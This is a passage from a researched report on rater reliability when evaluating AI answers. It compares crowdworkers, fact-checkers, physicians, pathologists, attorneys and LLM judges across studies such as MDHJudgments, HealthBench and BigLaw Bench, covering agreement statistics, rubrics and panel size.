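One of Snow and colleagues' tasks resembles checking an explanation against a source. Workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers was right 90% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such pairs. This suggests that a crowd can check a claim when given the relevant sentence, but someone rating a real explanation has to find that sentence first.

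### Generalists who check a source

For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) used a test to choose raters who would check summaries of science fiction stories. Raters saw a marked clause in a summary and decided whether the story supported it. The researchers had altered half of the clauses, for example by swapping a name or adding a "not".

Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.15 among the workers and 0.71 among the freelancers.

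Both groups were generalists who had the story to refer to. The test required no specialist knowledge, so the freelancers' advantage must have come from reading skill, care or motivation. A developer who is unhappy with crowdworkers' ratings may not need experts, at least for errors that raters can catch by checking a source.

By the earlier arithmetic, it would take about 27 of the Mechanical Turk workers to equal one freelancer, and probably more, because their mistakes don't look independent. If raters were right 62% of the time, flagged half the clauses and made their mistakes independently, their kappa would be about 0.06. The workers' kappa was 0.15, which suggests that they tended to make mistakes on the same clauses, though these figures come from a recruitment test and not a full experiment.

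Krishna and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show raters where to look. Freelancers judged 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses.

| Help given | Correct | Typical time per clause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds |
| Passages that software highlighted | 92% | 48 seconds |
| Passages that the researchers highlighted | 92% | 40 seconds |

The highlights sped up work on only the first few clauses of each summary. Freelancers said afterwards that they needed to read the whole document, because a highlighted passage could leave out which character it was about. The results might differ for careless readers, who had more room to improve.

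Breaking up the text helped more. Raters' scores for the same summary typically differed by about 8 points on a 100-point scale when they judged it clause by clause, compared with 14 when they gave it a single overall score.

Sources seem to help less with specialized text. Three of the freelancers, who had experience reading biomedical articles, also checked summaries of such articles. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the stories, although they had the full source both times. The summaries came from different systems, so the subject may not be the only cause.

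### Errors that first readers missed in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman's dataset, MDHJudgments, is the most direct test of whether more raters and better sources can make up for missing knowledge. It contains 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, divided into short sections. The answers came from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Cecil and Freedman prompted GPT-4.1 to include a factual error in each of its 140 answers.

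Twenty people made the first pass. The AI researchers and the students in medical training had to find at least one trustworthy source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they knew.

| | AI researchers | Students | Medical professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Catch rate, physicians' labels | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Catch rate, fact-checkers' labels | 35% | 23% | 11% |
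| Share of flags that physicians upheld | 90% | 89% | 80% |

Across all three groups, a single reader caught about 20% of the errors, the same rate as the generalist in the invented case. Some of these misses are excusable because first readers were instructed to expect most sections to be accurate and not to verify references, while later reviewers could count a false citation as an error. In 21% of the sections that physicians marked as wrong, at least one physician classified a comment as about citations.

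The medical professionals caught the fewest errors, which counts against the view that experts are always the better raters. Looking up a source may have helped the AI researchers more than training helped the professionals. But Cecil and Freedman did not design the first pass to compare the groups. The groups read different sections, and an AI researcher working on the project may have tried harder.

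Majority voting would have been of little use here, because two first readers rarely saw an error in the same section. Physicians upheld most flags, so a single reader's flag was much more informative than a majority vote.

### The 834 suspect sections

Cecil and Freedman then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to check each section for errors. They chose 834 sections for review based on its output and the first readers' verdicts.

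| Why the section went to review | Sections |
|---|---|
| First readers disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge saw an error | 389 |
| Nobody found the error that the prompt had asked for | 35 |
| First readers saw an error and the LLM judge did not | 8 |

Twenty-one general practitioners and 156 fact-checkers reviewed these sections separately. The physicians first judged a section from memory, then read the comments that the first readers or the LLM judge had written about it. They could change their verdict but did no research. The fact-checkers also began from memory, then looked for evidence from sources such as hospitals and health agencies before judging both the section and the comments.

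| Verdict | Physicians, from memory | Physicians, after the comments | Fact-checkers, from memory | Fact-checkers, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 65% | 85% | 47% | 75% |
| Needs research | 12% | – | 35% | – |
| Not wrong | 22% | 15% | 18% | 25% |

Physicians recognized more errors from memory than fact-checkers did, but after doing research, the fact-checkers recognized a larger share than the physicians had at first. The physicians' share rose to 85% after they saw the comments, but part of this increase may come from the wording of the question, which included an instruction to assume that the comments were correct. Physicians then marked as errors almost all the sections they had been unsure about.

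Neither group was consistent. Two fact-checkers reviewed the same section in 203 cases and agreed in 67% of them, with an alpha of about 0.15. The physicians' alpha was only 0.05. Of the 114 sections that two physicians reviewed, at least one physician saw no error in 24, and in 22 of those 24 the other physician saw one.

The physicians and fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 73% of sections, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.18. Fact-checkers predicted a physician's verdict about as well as a second physician did, although the figure for pairs of physicians is very uncertain. This is encouraging for the use of generalists with sources. But someone had already flagged these sections as suspect, and the reviewers could usually read a comment on what was wrong, so the hardest part of the work, noticing the error, was mostly done.

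In one case, a source may have corrected something the physician believed. A chatbot answer claimed that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. A fact-checker found a hospital guide stating that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more than others. The physician also marked the section as wrong, but for other reasons, and wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake.

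Another answer claimed that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue and dizziness. The fact-checker found no evidence for this and concluded the chatbot had made it up. The physician saw no error, even after reading a first reader's objection. A generalist who finds no evidence for a claim has to decide whether the claim is false or the search was poor, and that can require medical knowledge.

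### The LLM judge as an extra rater

The LLM judge caught 71% of the errors that physicians labeled and 80% of those that fact-checkers labeled, while a single first reader caught about 20%.

The judge's own flags had helped determine which sections were reviewed, so Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, along with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and scored the new verdicts against the same physicians' labels. GPT-5 caught 67% of errors and Gemini 59%. Slightly more than 80% of their flags were correct, compared with 90% for the original judge. Each model still caught about three times as many errors as a single person.

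The judge also missed errors, passing 173 of the 834 sections in which physicians found one. A developer who relied on it alone would have lost many correct flags from physicians.

The MDHJudgments results also show a risk in the plan that Duggan and colleagues suggest for images, in which experts review only the items that divide the crowd. In the ultrasound test, the crowd's label was right for 96% of the clips on which at least 80% of votes agreed. In MDHJudgments, no first reader had flagged the 389 sections in which only the judge saw an error, so a developer following this plan would have passed them all. Physicians rejected only 62 of the judge's flags in total, so by their verdict at least 327 of those 389 sections contained an error.

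### What the error rates describe

The sections that Cecil and Freedman sent to review had already been flagged for a possible error, so the shares that reviewers marked as wrong, up to 85%, don't describe ordinary chatbot text. If every section outside the 834 reviewed was sound, physicians found errors in about a third of the 2,161 sections with a medical claim. Even that figure is hard to apply elsewhere, because about a quarter of the answers came from a prompt that asked for an error. The low agreement is also specific to the reviewed sections, because few of them were plainly sound.

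First readers miss errors in other datasets too. Cecil and Freedman ran the same LLM judge on MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health that experts had already checked. They sent physicians 65 sections that the judge had flagged as containing an error but the experts had not, and the physicians found errors in 51. Some were trivial or not really medical, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb.

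Nobody knows how many errors both the people and the judge missed. To find out, physicians and fact-checkers would have to review a random sample of the unflagged sections.

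## Why experts disagree and how panels handle it

Physicians who reviewed the same suspect sections for Cecil and Freedman agreed only slightly more often than chance. A developer can reduce such disagreement by adjusting scores if some physicians are simply harsher than others, but not if they understood the patient's question differently.

### Where physicians' judgments differ

The largest collection of such judgments comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models. Physicians read a model's response and marked whether it met a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one response and one criterion.

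The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking criteria as met at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

To find the source of the differences, Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then divided the variation in these numbers among possible causes. Physician identity would account for a large share of the variation if a few harsh physicians had given most of the "not met" marks, and the criterion would account for a large share if most of those marks had gone to a few demanding criteria.

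| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first two shares correspond to standard deviations in pass rate of about 7 percentage points across physicians and 17 points across criteria. Differences in how harshly physicians grade therefore explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

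They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and describe it with two terms from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise is one physician's reaction to one case. For example, a physician who is lenient about most answers may be strict about chest pain. Occasion noise is the difference between what the same physician would say today and next week.

The 81.8% must also include something that isn't disagreement. If both physicians pass one response and both fail another on the same criterion, their marks vary because the responses differ. The analysis had no separate term for the response, so this variation ended up in the remainder too. The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of its size, because the variance between two physicians' marks on the same case is, on average, half the rate at which they split:

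variance within cases = 0.225 / 2 ≈ 0.113, or 62% of the total variance of 0.181

Harshness accounts for about 2 of those 62 percentage points. The other 60 reflect different reactions to the same case, including occasion noise. The remaining 22 or so of the 81.8 points reflect differences between responses that both physicians recognized. Disagreement is still the largest part, but it accounts for less than the full 81.8 points.

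Disagreement among physicians is hard to predict from the text of a case. A statistical model that used features such as length and wording could identify the disputed case in a pair of one disputed and one undisputed case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore can't easily assign extra raters to disputed cases in advance, and has to collect at least two ratings per case to find out which are disputed.

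### Middling answers and missing information

Physicians disagreed most about middling answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" marks. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half. The fitted curve for disagreement peaks in the middle and falls again for the worst answers, which suggests that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad ones.

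Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same marks measure both quality and disagreement. If nearly every mark is "met", few splits are possible. When Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality without the case in question, it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The evidence is weaker for bad answers than for good ones, since the 38.5% for the lowest group is well above average.

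Missing information had a clearer effect. For 711 of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the right answer was uncertain and why. Some users had left out something important or worded their question ambiguously, while others had asked questions that medicine has not settled.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
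| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split (splits divided by agreements) were about 2.5 times as high in the last group as in the first, 0.39 compared with 0.15. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

Physicians may disagree more when a question leaves out context than when the medical evidence is unsettled. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe and says nothing about their health. One physician pictures a healthy adult and accepts a general answer, while another thinks of patients with kidney disease and wants the model to ask first. When the evidence is unsettled, both physicians know that, and they can agree that a good response should admit it.

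The comparison is observational, since nobody added the missing details to the same conversations and had physicians judge them again. The criteria may also have differed between the groups. Across HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 30% of cases about asking for context and 19% of those about expressing uncertainty. The effect was smaller in a separate set of labels that recorded only whether a conversation contained enough context. There, the odds of disagreement were about 1.6 times as high when context was insufficient.

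Even so, a developer can act on this finding by giving raters a fuller patient history. But real users leave things out, and a test with complete histories no longer measures whether the model detects the omissions.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians judged cases in their own specialty differently from other cases, but their test could easily have missed an effect. They inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, which a language model had sorted by field. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell in the inferred specialty. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence from Hwang and colleagues that a close match between expert and topic matters.

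### Disagreement among pathologists

Physicians also disagree in work unrelated to AI. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 US pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies, using one slide per biopsy. Three leading breast pathologists had already examined the same slides separately and then agreed on a diagnosis for each. The 115 pathologists matched this panel's diagnosis 75.3% of the time.

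| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Panel members' own first diagnoses that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Halasey, in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, reports that many pathologists were unhappy because the result seemed to imply that nearly 25% of diagnoses might be wrong. The study doesn't establish that rate for ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult biopsies, and 30% of their slides showed atypia. If a clinic's biopsies were 60% benign, 5% atypia, 10% carcinoma in situ and 25% invasive cancer, and its pathologists agreed with the panel on each diagnosis as often as those in the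 study did, they would match the panel 87% of the time overall.

The 75.3% measures a different kind of agreement from the 77.5% of HealthBench cases on which physicians agreed, although the numbers are close. The pathologists chose among four diagnoses and were compared with a panel, while the HealthBench physicians chose between two marks and were compared with one another.

The figure for atypia is low because breast tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant, but a pathologist has to assign each sample to a category. Two pathologists can categorize the same cells differently, and so can one pathologist on different days. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who examined the same biopsy twice, six months apart, repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia. If physicians who rate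 AI explanations are similarly inconsistent with themselves on borderline cases, this occasion noise could account for much of the disagreement in HealthBench.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, pathologists evaluating the same 405 breast tumours agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, but 74.8% of the time on its grade, which describes how abnormal it looks. Readers can learn little from a single agreement figure for "experts" unless they know what the experts had to decide.

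The amount of disagreement also depends on the number of raters. When three pathologists measured a protein in lung tumours for *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, any two of them agreed 75% of the time, but all three agreed in only 62% of cases. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had only two physicians, so its 22.5% disagreement rate would probably be higher with more.

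### Rating sentences or whole answers

Raters may also disagree because an overall score combines too many judgments. Krishna and colleagues found that scores varied less when raters judged summaries clause by clause. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), also known as LongQAEval, tested whether this approach works for medical answers.

Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024. Six physicians took part, and three of them rated each answer on whether it was correct, addressed the question and explained the risks. Every physician rated some answers as a whole and others by judging up to six sentences separately. The table shows the physicians' chance-corrected agreement. It gives two figures for the sentence-level ratings because the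 researchers combined those scores in two ways.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Explanation of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A physician can usually tell whether a sentence is true from that sentence alone, but its relevance may depend on the rest of the answer. A sentence about how a drug works might seem irrelevant on its own but be necessary for the advice that follows. Risks are hard to rate whether the physician sees single sentences or the whole answer, because the physician has to think of warnings that the answer should have included.

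The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which, like Bennett's S, can be high just because raters seldom object. The answers averaged about 0.97 out of 1 for correctness in the sentence ratings, and two physicians who each approved 97% of answers at random would reach a kappa of 0.88.

The scores for the physicians' answers are better evidence that whole-answer ratings mix different qualities. These answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged the whole answer and 0.99 when they judged each sentence. They were shorter than the models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked them down for brevity even when asked only about correctness. If one rater penalizes brevity and another doesn't, they will disagree about "correctness" even if they agree on the medical facts.

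Rating an answer sentence by sentence took about 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Judging only three sentences took about half as long as judging six and gave similar results, but raters can't find errors in sentences they skip.

The physicians also rated six answers a second time. They gave the same whole-answer rating 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% for the explanation of risks. Six answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but a panel is unlikely to agree about risks if each member's own ratings are inconsistent.

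### Votes, discussion and adjudication

Suppose five physicians rate an explanation. Four pass it, and the fifth flags a dangerous drug interaction. The explanation passes by majority vote. That is the right result if the fifth physician was mistaken, but not if the other four didn't know about the interaction. When Umerenkov and colleagues reviewed explanations that only one of three doctors had flagged, they often found that the concern was valid.

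A vote may not produce a result. Two raters who disagree are tied, as in most disputed HealthBench cases. With more than two possible answers, even a larger panel can fail to settle on one. The pathologists in *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* graded a protein in 201 tumours on a four-step scale and reached no consensus on three of the tumours.

In a discussion, the fifth physician can explain the interaction and the others can check it. The breast pathologists who set the diagnoses for Elmore and colleagues first recorded their own diagnoses separately. They agreed unanimously on 180 of 240 biopsies and settled the other 60 through discussion in meetings. The separate diagnoses are valuable because they show how much the panel disagreed before its members could influence one another.

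A discussion can also end in agreement because one member is senior or persistent. For 17 of the biopsies the panel had to discuss, its final diagnosis differed from the most common diagnosis among the 115 pathologists. The panel had more expertise and time, but the comparison can't show which diagnosis was right.

Adjudication costs less because the extra expert reviews only the disputed items. Bai and colleagues, for example, had a third oncologist help settle disagreements between two others. How much this improves the labels depends on what the adjudicator knows that the first raters didn't. Suppose two experts like the one in the invented example of 1,000 explanations make their mistakes independently.

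| Who decides | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 60% | 10% |
| Two experts, with a third of the same skill for disputed items | 65% | 3% |
| Two experts, with an adjudicator who is always right | 84% | 1% |

The first two experts would disagree on 240 explanations, about a quarter of the total, and the adjudicator would review only those. If the adjudicator is as skilled as the first two experts and has no extra help, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. More time, sources or the first raters' comments could improve on that. But even a perfect adjudicator would never see 32 of the 200 flawed explanations, because both experts would have passed them.

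A panel can also leave the disagreement unresolved and record the split, for example that four of five physicians passed the explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the split, because a single "correct" label makes a model that agrees with a minority of physicians look the same as one that is simply wrong. A developer could use the share of approvals as the reward in training.

Estimating the share of experts who would pass an explanation takes more than two raters. If 80% of all physicians would pass it, two chosen at random would both pass it 64% of the time, split 32% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time. The recorded share would be 100%, 50% or 0%.

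Keeping the spread of ratings is also more useful for some questions than for others. Physicians may reasonably disagree about whether an explanation needs another warning, and it is useful to know what share of them want one. But the drug interaction is either real or not, and a label of "80% acceptable" would hide the one important comment.

### How reliability grows with panel size

When raters give scores, a panel can average them. This helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the explanations as the raters commonly see them. Suppose it is 0.43 for one rater. Of every 100 units of variation, 43 are then common to the raters and 57 come from that rater alone. Averaging three raters keeps the 43 and cuts the 57 to a third:

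43 / (43 + 57/3) = 43 / 62 ≈ 0.69

With five raters, the result is 43 / (43 + 57/5) ≈ 0.79. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 0.43 in this example is only illustrative, although a well-known study reports the same number. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, had 20 clinicians score 56 AI-written clinical notes and answers to patients. The average intraclass correlation between clinicians, a common measure of reliability, was 0.43. An earlier version of the paper by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) explains that they calculated it for the average score of two clinicians. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives the figure for one:

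r = 0.43 / (2 − 0.43) ≈ 0.27

| Number of raters | If one rater has 0.43 | If two raters together have 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

A developer who mistook 0.43 for the reliability of one clinician would expect a panel of five to reach 0.79, but reaching it would take ten. The 0.43 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.59, and some pairs of clinicians may have had as few as two texts in common.

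HealthBench's rough kappa of 0.36 can serve as an estimate of one physician's reliability. The average of two physicians would have a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take about seven. Each added rater raises reliability by less than the one before, and a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more raters per explanation and more explanations.

The formula assumes the raters' quirks are unrelated. A misconception they all share counts towards reliability, even though it makes the scores less accurate. The formula also applies only to averages, not to votes on whether to reject an explanation.

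### Whether disagreement makes experts useless

If physicians split on more than a fifth of cases, the label depends partly on which physicians the developer hired. Someone could therefore argue against paying for experts, because a cheaper rater's opinion might be just as good.

Experts can disagree on borderline cases and still agree on clear errors, which weakens this argument. Suppose two experts independently judge 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are clearly wrong, 300 are borderline and 600 are clearly sound.

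| Kind of explanation | Number | Each expert flags | The two experts disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | 100 | 95% | about 10 |
| Borderline | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Clearly sound | 600 | 5% | 57 |

The two experts disagree on about 22% of the explanations, close to the rate in HealthBench, but each catches 95% of the clear errors. Two people who flagged every tenth explanation without reading it would disagree on only 18% and catch 10% of the clear errors. The disagreement rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether experts are worth hiring.

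The pathologists fit this description fairly well, with 96% agreement on invasive cancer and 48% on atypia. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* likewise reports good agreement on high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ but only moderate agreement on low-grade cases.

Two doctors who searched clinical texts for planted errors caught about 81% and 71% of them. In the study by Umerenkov and colleagues, the three doctors who rated AI explanations rarely flagged the same ones. Either most of the flaws were borderline or the doctors overlooked errors they would have recognized if shown them. Better instructions might help with borderline flaws, but catching overlooked errors takes more time or more raters.

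Borderline cases can also matter a great deal. When the panel diagnosed atypia, 35% of the other pathologists' diagnoses were less serious and 17% were more serious, and a patient's follow-up or treatment may depend on which diagnosis her doctor receives. A developer who excludes disputed explanations from a test may remove some of the advice that most affects patients.

HealthBench's data cannot show that experts add nothing, because that would require comparing their catch rates with those of untrained people on the same cases. Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists who saw few breast biopsies each week matched the panel less often than those who saw many. The panel came from the same profession and may share its habits, but the result suggests that experience matters even in a field where experts often disagree.

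## Whether expert standards can be written down for others to apply

The HealthBench physicians had a written criterion for every judgment and still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Generalists or language models can apply an expert's standard only if the criteria are clear enough for them to use and cover the errors that matter.

### How a rubric turns judgment into points

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for knee pain. A physician writes four yes-or-no criteria and assigns points to each. A rater then uses them to score two explanations invented for this example.

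| Criterion | Points | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Does not suggest stopping warfarin | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as a usually safer painkiller | 2 | Yes | No |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, so the explanations get 100% and 80%. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the same calculation to train models. In their formula, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the explanation meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

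score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights express part of the physician's judgment. An explanation that left out only the bleeding warning would score 60%. If all four criteria counted equally, it would score 75%, the same as one that left out only paracetamol.

Suppose the first explanation also recommends a vitamin K tablet with each dose of ibuprofen to cancel the bleeding risk. Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so a patient who followed this advice could develop a blood clot. None of the four criteria mentions vitamin K, so the explanation keeps its 10 points and scores higher than a safe one. Training a model on these scores would not penalize it for giving the same advice.

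The physician could add a criterion about vitamin K after seeing the error, but the next model may make a different error. A general criterion such as "Contains no dangerous advice" would cover both errors, but only a rater with medical knowledge could apply it reliably.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. The researchers chose 30 after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones gave too much weight to minor details. All 30 criteria count equally, so the score doesn't reflect how serious an error is, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

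Physicians answered 285 of these cases themselves, and other physicians found that the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Physicians may leave out a lot when they answer, or the rubrics may include more than a good answer needs. In either case, a model could outscore a physician by mentioning more without giving better advice. The 11 models in the test also met generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer, 60% of the time, compared with 39% for criteria about clinical content.

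### Attorneys with and without a rubric

Yang and colleagues tested how much of an attorney's judgment a rubric preserves. They used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, 16 about business transactions and 14 about litigation, such as listing objections to a subpoena. Fifty-one practising attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

To compare the two methods, the researchers needed a quality ranking independent of both. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the documents and told it to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience judged the resulting differences realistic.

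For each task, an attorney received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated from task to task. The expert-written rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the higher-level document won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
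| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. Random orders give an average of 0. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation for each of the 30 tasks from all the attorneys' judgments combined, then averaged the results.

Combining judgments explains how comparisons that were right only 67% of the time gave a correlation of 0.908. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If the attorneys made their mistakes independently, the majority result of 17 comparisons would be right about 93% of the time. Adding attorneys would not improve the rubric results in the same way, because if the criteria give points for the wrong things, everyone who applies them correctly makes the same mistake.

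In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, the higher-level and lower-level documents earned the same points, as the two warfarin explanations did on the first three criteria. When the points differed, the higher-level document earned more points only slightly more often than the lower-level one did.

### What the constructed quality levels can show

The "excellent" documents were also the longest, typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the longer document was the higher-level one, so an attorney who always preferred the longer document would have matched the intended order almost every time.

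Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 12 of the attorneys. They kept the "excellent" documents but had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker ones. Over 300 matched comparisons, the share of attorneys' choices that went to the "excellent" document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped each side equally, documents of equal length would fall halfway between:

(70.3% + 43.7%) / 2 = 57.0%

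By this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the original above-chance preference for "excellent" documents. Adjusting for length leaves a preference of 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the rubric scores came from documents that also differed in length. The estimate is uncertain, and some of the length effect may be legitimate because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. The new versions may also have improved when the model had more room to write.

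The most experienced attorneys followed the intended order least often. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level document in 56% of comparisons, while those with up to seven years did so in about 74%. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the gap may be due to chance, or experienced attorneys may value something other than what the prompt specified, such as a shorter document.

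The study therefore gives good evidence that comparisons recover the prompted quality levels faster and better than these rubrics. It doesn't establish that comparisons are better at finding legal errors, because Yang and colleagues didn't plant any. Other rubrics might also have done better. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% concerned one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness.

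Practising attorneys also applied the rubrics, so the experiment does not test whether generalists could use them. Comparing generalists with and without a rubric would be more informative on this question than the comparison with unaided attorneys.

### LLM judges compared with experts

Many developers give the rubric to an LLM judge instead of a generalist. Yang and colleagues had eight models repeat the attorneys' work, and all eight recovered the intended order better from comparisons than from rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level document in 89% of comparisons, while the attorneys did so in 67%. This doesn't show that Opus 4.8 judges legal work better, because a closely related model had written the documents to fit a description of quality, and Opus 4.8 may have recognized that style or preferred the longer document.

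The rubrics' penalties caused a further problem with one judge, GPT-5.4. From the lowest level to the highest, it awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 for faults. Longer documents give a judge more to penalize. After the deductions, the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" documents scored lowest.

An early comparison found only moderate agreement between LLM judges and experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to questions in their field. The LLM judges, which are now out of date, agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

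A newer judge did better, but it still agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Six medical experts, who could see the official answers, decided whether four models' answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, judged the same answers, and its kappa with the experts was 0.649 on 743 answers. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.921 on a small set of control answers, after Lasik and colleagues removed one expert as an outlier.

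The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and the judge accepted 270. Together with the kappa, these counts imply the following verdicts:

| | Experts rejected | Experts accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejected | 440 | 33 | 473 |
| Judge accepted | 83 | 187 | 270 |
| Total | 523 | 220 | 743 |

Measured against the experts' verdicts, the judge had a catch rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 15%. A senior physician then reviewed 74 disagreements. Lasik and colleagues conclude that LLM judges rely more on overlap with the official answer and often miss errors elsewhere in the response. For example, a model might name the right disease and then add a false statement about it that the official answer doesn't mention, just as the warfarin rubric doesn't mention vitamin K.

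LLM judges do best on narrow questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites 89% agreement with experts on factual claims in hospital summaries, but 73% on more subjective criteria for mental health counselling. When Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the detailed instructions they had written for physicians, its agreement with the physicians did not consistently rise. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o sometimes agreed with the physicians at least as much as they agreed with one another, but Bologna and colleagues still recommend LLM judges only as a supplement to experts.

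### When a judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another

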